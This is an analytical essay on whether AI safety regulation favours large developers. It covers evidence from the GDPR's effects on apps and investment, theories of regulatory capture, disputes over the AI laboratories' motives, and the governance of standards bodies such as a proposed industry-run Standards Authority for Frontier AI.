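The figures on lost apps that O'Keefe and Frazier cite come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that the store lost about a third of its apps and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. Most of the apps that left had few users, so consumers lost little when they disappeared. The missing new apps mattered more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000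 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The team's estimate of consumers' losses is based on these missing apps and excludes any benefit from better privacy.

A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the exit to Google, which announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed apps that nobody had updated to meet them. This was Google's first large clear-out in ten years. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR. Roughly 600,000 apps disappeared from Google's store between late March and the end of April 2018, before the law applied, and another 750,000 between mid-May and October. But the model that Janßen and colleagues use in the original study predicts that existing apps will leave when the law takes effect, not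 before.

The critique is convincing about exits but weaker on entry. The number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. That number began falling before May 2018, but developers planning an app in 2017 already knew the law was coming. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out another worldwide change in the app business, so the 47.2% is better treated as an upper estimate of the law's effect.

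Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey could reach only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. It is good evidence that the law stopped some products, but it doesn't show that large developers gained.

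Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested that more directly. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media features. One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

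Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where vendor use remained 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The rebound is hard to interpret because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law, so they trust their short-run figures most. The results later appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *Privacy and Market Concentration*.

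These small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, which high compliance costs of their own wouldn't explain. A website may have judged a large vendor legally safer, or simply better. The bank's contract could harm an exempt startup in the same way, and an exemption in the law would not prevent this.

The main study of investment, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared the number of venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, EU ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher. The reduction was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports in its abstract that the amounts raised also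 fell.

The comparison can overstate the EU's loss if investment moves from the EU to the United States. If each region starts with 100 deals and the law moves ten of them to the United States, the EU ends up with 18% fewer deals than the United States (90 against 110), although it has lost only 10%. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, which makes it less likely that investment moving to the United States explains the whole gap. Something unrelated to the law may also have affected European startups in 2018.

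*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, since a general European slump would affect both. It found a relative decline of 19.2% in European deals with American investors and no EU investors, concentrated where the GDPR mattered most. The figure covers only this type of deal, and some of those American investors may have found a European partner instead of staying away.

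Profits give the most direct comparison by company size. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper funded by Citi, found that companies exposed to the GDPR lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice that share, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Together, the studies make it likely that the GDPR was harder on small and new companies than on large ones, at least in its first year. The size of the effect is much less certain.

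### From privacy law to frontier AI

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, from Google to a two-person app studio, while SB 53 applies to a handful of companies. A study of app studios under the GDPR is therefore useful evidence about the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which also cover small software companies, but much less useful for assessing SB 53, which exempts them.

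Besides adding fixed costs, the GDPR restricted the use of personal data for targeted advertising, and in the German survey 38% of developers that relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Johnson's review cites an estimate that the law was equivalent to a 20% tax on storing data, a cost that rises with the amount stored. A small app may have closed because it lost its advertising income, not because it couldn't afford the paperwork. Frontier safety laws don't take away a startup's main source of revenue in this way.

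The effect of uncertainty may carry over better to AI. Investors in 2018 didn't know what regulators would accept as compliance, and the INFORMS summary suggests this as one reason for the fall in deals. AI companies face similar uncertainty when a law requires them to manage "risk" but the technical standards explaining how to do so are years late. If uncertainty was a large part of the problem, clearer rules would help small companies even if the rules were no cheaper to follow.

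Data on market entry and funding since the new AI rules began can't yet show much about whether the rules favour large developers. By October 2026, SB 53 had been in force for nine months, and the Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for about two months. Investment in AI was also changing quickly for reasons unrelated to either law. Even with more time, statistics on frontier developers will be of limited use because there are so few of them. If there were ten, a single closure would be a 10% fall. The high-risk rules should allow a much better test after they begin to apply in December 2027. They cover many small companies, and they apply to some uses of AI but not others. Researchers could therefore compare covered and uncovered uses before and after the rules apply, much as Jin and colleagues compared industries that depend on data with those that don't.

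## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from ordinary influence

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the consistent or repeated movement of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it. A rule that protects large developers from competition may instead be the result of bad drafting, in which case it is not capture.

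Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Some critics say the largest AI laboratories want regulation because it would shut out competitors, while others say they are blocking any regulation that would restrain them. Economists have good explanations of why a company might do either, but a motive doesn't show that the company acted on it or that it succeeded.

### Why a company might want regulation

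The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

Established firms often value control over entry more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. He thought the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refinery.

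His best evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking business from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. The difference makes sense only as protection for the railways, because a truck that served a single station wasn't competing with them, and a truck does the same damage to the roads whichever stations it serves.

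Stigler argues that voters put up with such rules because they can't vote on each one separately. They elect representatives with wide discretion, whom an organised industry can then lobby.

Stigler's claim was too sweeping, as a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket argues. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still reduce competition. For example, the US requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective is easier for large companies to meet than for small ones.

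A company can gain from backing a costly rule if the rule might drive out a rival. Suppose a proposed safety test would cost the largest laboratory $10 million and had a 30% chance of driving out a rival whose exit would be worth $50 million to the laboratory. The expected gain is 30% of $50 million, or $15 million. That exceeds the cost, so the laboratory has a financial incentive to support the test even if the test does nothing for safety.

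The result depends heavily on the numbers. The laboratory would lose money on average if the chance of driving out the rival were below 20%, or if it had to spend another $6 million on lobbying. If two large laboratories shared the benefit of the rival's exit equally, each would spend $10 million for an expected gain of $7.5 million, so neither would want the test.

The rival doesn't have to leave for the strategy to work. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant company can profit from a rule that makes its competitors' products more expensive to supply, because they then sell less and the market price rises. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Before it adjusts its own output, their model gives the price rise as:

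price rise = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ (R × S))

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. D measures how readily customers buy less when the price rises, R is the rivals' share of the market, and S measures how readily rivals change their output when the price changes.

If rivals have 40% of the market, S is 2.5, and D is 1, the price rises by half the increase in the rivals' marginal cost. A rule that adds $4 to that cost would raise the price by $2. If the rule adds only $1 to the dominant company's average cost, the company earns an extra $1 on each unit it sells. But if D is 4 because customers are much more willing to go without, the price rises by only 80 cents and the company earns 20 cents less on each unit.

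Many AI safety duties, such as writing a safety framework, impose fixed costs. They don't raise marginal cost, so they don't raise prices that way. They help a dominant developer only if they drive rivals out or keep new ones from entering. A duty to have staff review a share of all chatbot conversations would raise marginal cost, because each new customer would add to the work.

### Allies and hidden information

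A company that asks for protection from competition gets little sympathy, so it benefits from allies who want the same rule for a better reason. Bruce Yandle described such a coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they closed legal competitors for the day.

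Yandle got the idea from reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. He also noticed that an agency may prefer a simple rule that applies to everyone, even when a more flexible rule would be cheaper for the public, because the simple rule is easier to enforce and leaves the agency fewer decisions to get wrong.

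The two groups don't have to conspire, or even talk to each other. The bootleggers' support also doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The theory explains why a rule might pass and who might profit from it, but not whether the rule is good.

An industry can also exploit information the government lacks. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). Their model has a legislature, an agency and a company that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds evidence of those costs, which it can reveal or hide. A company with low costs gains if the legislature believes they are high, so it has a reason to reward the agency's officials for hiding the evidence. The reward might be a well-paid job later rather than a bribe.

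Suppose a laboratory could protect its models from theft for $20 million but tells legislators it would cost $100 million. If legislators believe the claim, they may drop the requirement or pay most of the cost. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials who uncover the true figure, or by writing the rule so that less money depends on that figure. Carpenter and Moss object that theoretical models of this type lack specific empirical tests and have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. The underlying problem does exist in AI, though, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does.

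### Rules that are too heavy and rules that are too weak

Stigler and his followers worried mainly about industries that acquire regulation. An industry can also weaken a rule, delay it or stop it from passing, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". They think most public complaints about capture in recent decades have been about this kind.

Corrosive capture is often easier to organise than capture that creates barriers to entry. If a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each, a $20 million campaign with a 30% chance of stopping it would save them $30 million on average. Each company would pay $2 million and expect to save $3 million, so all ten have a reason to support the campaign. A barrier to entry divides an industry because some companies gain from it while others lose.

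One method of capture is to move a decision to a friendlier authority. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of a regulator using its jurisdiction to weaken existing rules. A federal AI law that replaced state laws could also weaken existing rules if it put little in their place, but it could instead replace three inconsistent laws with a single better one.

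In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts about industry's influence on American AI policy. Some described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold so that the Act covered fewer models.

A single rule can be too weak for one company and too burdensome for another. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new spending on safety, while their competitors would have to catch up. For example, if the leading laboratories already run a cheap test that misses serious faults, a law requiring that test would spare them from having to run a better one and would add to a newcomer's costs.

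The right remedy also depends on how severe the capture is. Suppose an AI safety rule would have been worth $100 million to the public, after costs, without industry influence. If lobbying reduces that to $40 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. The public is still better off than with no rule, so legislators should repair the rule rather than repeal it. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $20 million, the capture is strong, and repeal may be best. But when strong capture has made a rule too feeble, repeal would complete the weakening that the industry sought, and legislators would do better to replace the rule.

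### What resembles capture

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision. It can fail, and it can improve the decision. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a proposed test gives different results each time, and the regulator adopts a more reliable one. The developer has lobbied successfully and the public is better off. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest.

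A regulator that relies on industry expertise isn't necessarily captured either, since the leading laboratories know the most about testing the largest models. The danger is that the regulator can't check what they say. In the same example, the developer might recommend the new test because it knows its own model will pass. The conversation with the regulator could be identical in both cases, so it helps if somebody outside the industry can run both tests.

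Sometimes a company's interest matches the public's. An airline wants passengers to believe that flying is safe, and a careful AI developer may want rules because an accident at a careless competitor would hurt the whole industry. We therefore cannot tell whether the public lost from the fact that a company benefited.

Rules can also fail without industry influence. Legislators misunderstand technology, agencies run out of money, and thresholds that made sense when they were set become outdated. A failure that no company pushed for isn't capture, even if several companies profit from it.

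The hardest case is cultural capture, in which officials come to see problems as the industry sees them. An official who has spent years with AI engineers may sincerely believe, without any bribe or threat, that only engineers can judge AI risks. Carpenter and Moss still require the usual evidence that the change in thinking harmed the public and that companies deliberately set out to produce it. This test excludes much ordinary groupthink, which can do just as much damage.

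### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

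Much of the older research fails the third requirement. Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's real purpose from its effects. But nearly every law makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some. The economist Kip Viscusi, for instance, noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have lasted because American laws are hard to change, or because the public supported it.

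The standard is hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that people rarely agree on what the public interest is, and that Carpenter and Moss themselves can't name a case that meets all three requirements without controversy. Their closest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which allowed no new major airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. They say that even there, proof that the airlines caused the policy is hard to find. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but believe that false accusations are the more common mistake.

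That standard is reasonable for judging a finished rule, but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions with a draft, because the harm hasn't happened yet and much of the evidence doesn't exist. A legislature doesn't need proof of capture before it makes companies publish their comments on a bill, though more drastic remedies should require more proof.

### The dispute over the laboratories' motives

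Large laboratories' requests for regulation do not show that the regulation is captured, though people often argue that they do. The three-part standard requires an account of the public interest and evidence that a rule became worse, and this argument provides neither. A request does show that a company acted, but it is not evidence that the company wanted a bad rule.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He predicted that it would come to take the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Showing capture would require checking what the commission did.

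In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture against an AI company. He said that Anthropic was using fear to pursue this strategy and that the resulting state laws were hurting startups. Anthropic had publicly supported California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

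Amodei's answer is strong on barriers to entry, because a laboratory that wanted to crush small competitors would gain little from a law that exempts them from all but its lighter duties. The answer is weaker on the other kind of capture. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one meant little extra work, and such a company might support a modest law in the hope of avoiding a stricter one. Nothing in the exchange shows that Anthropic had this aim. Better evidence would be whether it supported or opposed the clauses that would have burdened it most, such as the outside audit that legislators removed from the bill.

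Critics of OpenAI have mostly accused it of resisting rules. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, said OpenAI was using subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the nonprofit. SB 53 became law, so even if Calvin was right about the motive, anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the pressure changed the bill's text.

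The think tank R Street makes a more general accusation, counting Anthropic and OpenAI among the dominant companies that have a reason to seek regulation. It casts campaigners for AI safety as the Baptists and accepts that many of them are sincere. It gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the public fears the technology, legislators depend on companies to explain it, and competition is reducing the leading companies' profits.

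The first two are persuasive. The third is less so, because R Street also reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. In a market like that, each company would get only a small part of the benefit of driving out one rival. The leading companies would have to exclude a group of competitors for the strategy to be worthwhile, and a law that requires a few million dollars of paperwork is unlikely to exclude companies that spend hundreds of millions on training.

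R Street also equates the outcome of such a coalition with that of direct industry lobbying, without asking whether the rule is worth having. A law that prevented a deadly accident and slightly increased Anthropic's market share would be a good law, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting it.

Companies can also use accusations of capture to oppose rules they would have to follow, by claiming that their competitors wrote them. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations are sincere, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta published the weights of its models, so strict rules could have hurt both. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the founders of a political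 fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

That doesn't make the accusations false. A self-interested person can be right about someone else's self-interest, and the same test should apply to companies on both sides. But the accuser's proposed remedy matters. Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture often come with a demand to abolish the rule or agency. R Street concludes that private bodies should govern AI instead, competing for the trust of users and developers. One of its models is the credit-rating agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high marks to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued those securities paid for the ratings. Private governance can also be captured, and the company under inspection is often the inspector's customer.

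### What interviews and news reports can show

Two studies have tried to describe capture in AI policy systematically. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to think about protecting a market. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

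The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | influencing research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withholding or selecting information | 9 |
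| Status | using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | influencing press coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. Several experts mentioned companies' voluntary safety policies, which give legislators a ready-made model for a law. Another said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else involved. Neither practice is capture in itself, since a voluntary policy may be a good model and technical details do matter.

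The counts measure how many interviews raised a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. That makes the answers easier to compare, but it may have prompted experts to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, so the experts had no shared idea of the public interest to judge a policy against.

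Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, avoiding or breaking the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then searched 100 articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common groups were influence over knowledge and public debate and avoiding or breaking the law. Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers saw as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

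Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection the researchers had built while discussing capture, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the combined figure depends heavily on how many articles came from each source.

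The low figure for Reuters may understate how common lobbying is, because much of it happens in private and a reporter covering a summit may never hear about it. Of the 17 interviewees, 13 named advocacy as one of the most important channels. News articles are better at showing what companies and politicians say in public, which may be one reason public debate came out so high.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and partly agreed on 44, while their choices didn't overlap on the other 35. They then resolved their differences through discussion and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. This made the final labels more careful than the first ones, but another team using the same list could easily reach a different total.

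The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition. It includes exaggerating what AI can do, sponsoring events and ignoring existing laws. Breaching copyright, for example, isn't capture unless the company also gets the rule or its enforcement changed. With categories this wide, the researchers found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. They acknowledge that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. These counts fall well short of supporting their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

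Neither method can establish that a company changed a particular rule for the worse. For example, California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53. An expert might suspect a company's lobbyists, and a news article might report that the lobbyists had met the bill's author. But legislators might also have decided that too few qualified auditors existed, or that Newsom would veto SB 53 as he had SB 1047. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the successive drafts, the companies' letters about them, and an account from the people who made the change.

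## Who writes, funds and checks AI standards

Drafts and letters of that kind are easier to find for a state law than for a technical standard, because standards committees do most of their work in private. Companies can influence a standard by having employees help write it, funding the body that issues it, and hiring the auditor who checks their compliance. None of this is capture in itself, but the rules on committee seats, funding and audits affect how easily a company could bend a standard to its own interests.

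### Seats on drafting committees

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI Act, divides its work among five working groups. Experts join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, which may charge a fee, and they or their employers usually pay for their time and travel. If following one working group properly takes 300 hours a year at €60 an hour, plus four trips at €1,500 each, it costs €24,000 a year, or €120,000 for all five groups. A large software company could easily afford this, but a consumer group with three employees would need nearly all of one employee's time, since 1,500 hours is close to a full working year.

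Attendance matters because the committees work by consensus. The international definition of consensus requires the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues", which is less than unanimity. Sustaining opposition means attending repeatedly. If a consumer representative objects in March to changing a "shall" to a "should" but can't afford to attend in June, the group may conclude that the opposition has ended.

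National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and larger countries' votes count for more. Since 2022, under EU law, only representatives of these bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Companies therefore can't vote directly, but their employees can sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes. A multinational with offices in Berlin, Paris and Dublin can do this in three countries. To partly offset this influence, the EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. These organisations can attend and comment but not vote.

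The best-known count of who takes part is *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society.

CEN and CENELEC describe their system as open to all interested parties, with consensus and national voting to keep any one group from dominating. A consumer group may join, but it still has to fund the 1,500 hours it would spend taking part. Counting members doesn't show whether they changed anything. Some consultants may work for small companies or public bodies, and a committee that writes test methods for software needs people who build software. A record of who proposed each change to a clause and whether the committee accepted it would be better evidence of influence. The European Ombudsman's call for more openness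 would help if it led to such a record.

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and took comments on their drafts from nearly 1,000 participants. But Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl objected in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that the model developers also had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most civil society groups had far less direct contact. The Commission announced these workshops publicly and said it would share minutes with all participants.

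Whether the workshops were justified is disputed, though nobody disputes that they took place. The developers' expertise was a good reason to consult them, but they had an advantage because other participants, who read the minutes afterwards, couldn't respond to them during the discussion. A second workshop on the same clauses with outside safety researchers would have been a cheap way to reduce that advantage.

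Developers would have had some leverage even if critics had been given equal access, because signing the code is optional. Meta refused to sign. If every large developer had done the same, the code would have been of little use, so its drafters had a reason to keep the companies content.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the most capable models. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would provide most of its money because, he argues, testing needs highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

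The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier", whatever its country of origin. Models below that level, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

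This design avoids some of the problems with compute thresholds because it is based on what a model can do. It also gives the body a lot of power over competition, since whoever sets the benchmarks decides which companies face a 30-day review. Hassabis expects the laboratories to help develop the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune their models to the questions. The risk of capture is therefore highest in the early period, and he doesn't say when that period would end.

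Other industry leaders want more direct government control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Industry funding can push a standards body to weaken its tests even if nobody there is dishonest. Suppose membership is voluntary and three laboratories each pay $100 million of a $300 million budget. A laboratory that dislikes a new test can threaten to leave, which would cut the body's income by a third. The body's managers may then soften the test to protect their employees' jobs.

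The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to the bank-funded credit ratings of 2008. It proposes separating the money for different tasks. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only funds from outside the industry could pay for deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". In the example, the laboratory's threat to leave would then endanger funding for the computers but not for the people who write the test. The separation would be incomplete because specialists who write standards may hope to work at a laboratory later.

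### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The federal version stalled when a White House draft executive order to create a public-private body failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

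The organization's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, is the fullest secondary account and describes four planned tasks: supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, working out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations, but they might be later if their models became capable enough.

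By early December 2026 the companies had not publicly confirmed a launch or explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

With Meta excluded, the founders would mainly be imposing costs on themselves, so the usual accusation that they are creating barriers to entry is harder to sustain in the short run. The greater immediate danger is that the authority will turn the founders' existing promises into the industry's standard, which a legislature might then copy into law.

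### What FINRA's record shows

Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Those firms fund it, but its rules require more public members than industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations still sees a risk of "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

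*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints about FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A hypothetical firm that saved $5 million a year by neglecting its duties and paid a $10 million fine every four years would come out $10 million ahead over that period.

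Another complaint is that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so. The label warns investors that a brokerage is high-risk. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities litigation, analysed public records of complaints, regulatory actions and links to expelled firms, and identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received the label.

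This is fairly good evidence that FINRA was slow to use its new power. But SLCG works on securities lawsuits, and it judged for itself which firms deserved the label. One year is also a short time to judge a new procedure. More importantly, none of these complaints compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and an agency short of money might have labelled no firms either.

Even a perfect record at FINRA would tell us little about an authority with no government behind it. An American brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so it can't escape a strict rule by leaving. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. The Standards Authority, as reported, would rely on industry money as FINRA does, but would have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor to limit the industry's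 influence.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting Hassabis's scheme on a voluntary basis, but told Kahn's readers, in effect, that it needs independent audits of compliance and a clear timetable for becoming mandatory. Both would address the leverage participants have because they are free to leave.

### Antitrust and the companies outside

Cooperation between competitors can also violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers lose nothing if three laboratories agree on how to report a security flaw, but an agreement to delay every new model by six months would make customers wait longer and reduce the pressure on the laboratories to compete.

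Courts have dealt with capture of a private standard before. Around 1980, a large American manufacturer of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. It and other steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the private association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel manufacturer could be liable under antitrust law even though governments routinely adopted the code. Antitrust law can therefore reach blatant vote-packing, but the ruling came about eight years after the vote, when the association's decision had already affected the market.

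Some AI companies have asked for more legal certainty before they cooperate. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, distrusts the request and said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The article also quotes two former antitrust officials and the Justice Department's current antitrust head, who largely agreed that existing law leaves room for real safety work. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering coordination on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

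The antitrust risk depends on the type of cooperation. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, and a similar statement could cover test methods and incident reports for AI. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such plans. So the Standards Authority could probably publish a test for biological risks without special permission. Coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis suggested a standards body might also do, would need much more care and probably the government's involvement.

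Smaller competitors have made the same complaint in stronger terms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them, though his company competes with the standards body's founders. An open membership rule and a published reason for each threshold would answer much of his complaint.

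Meta's objection goes further. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company wants each developer to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He argues that laboratories already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and they do have some, since an accident would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But if a company causes a $50 billion disaster and can pay only $10 billion, others bear the remaining $40 billion, so the company has an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

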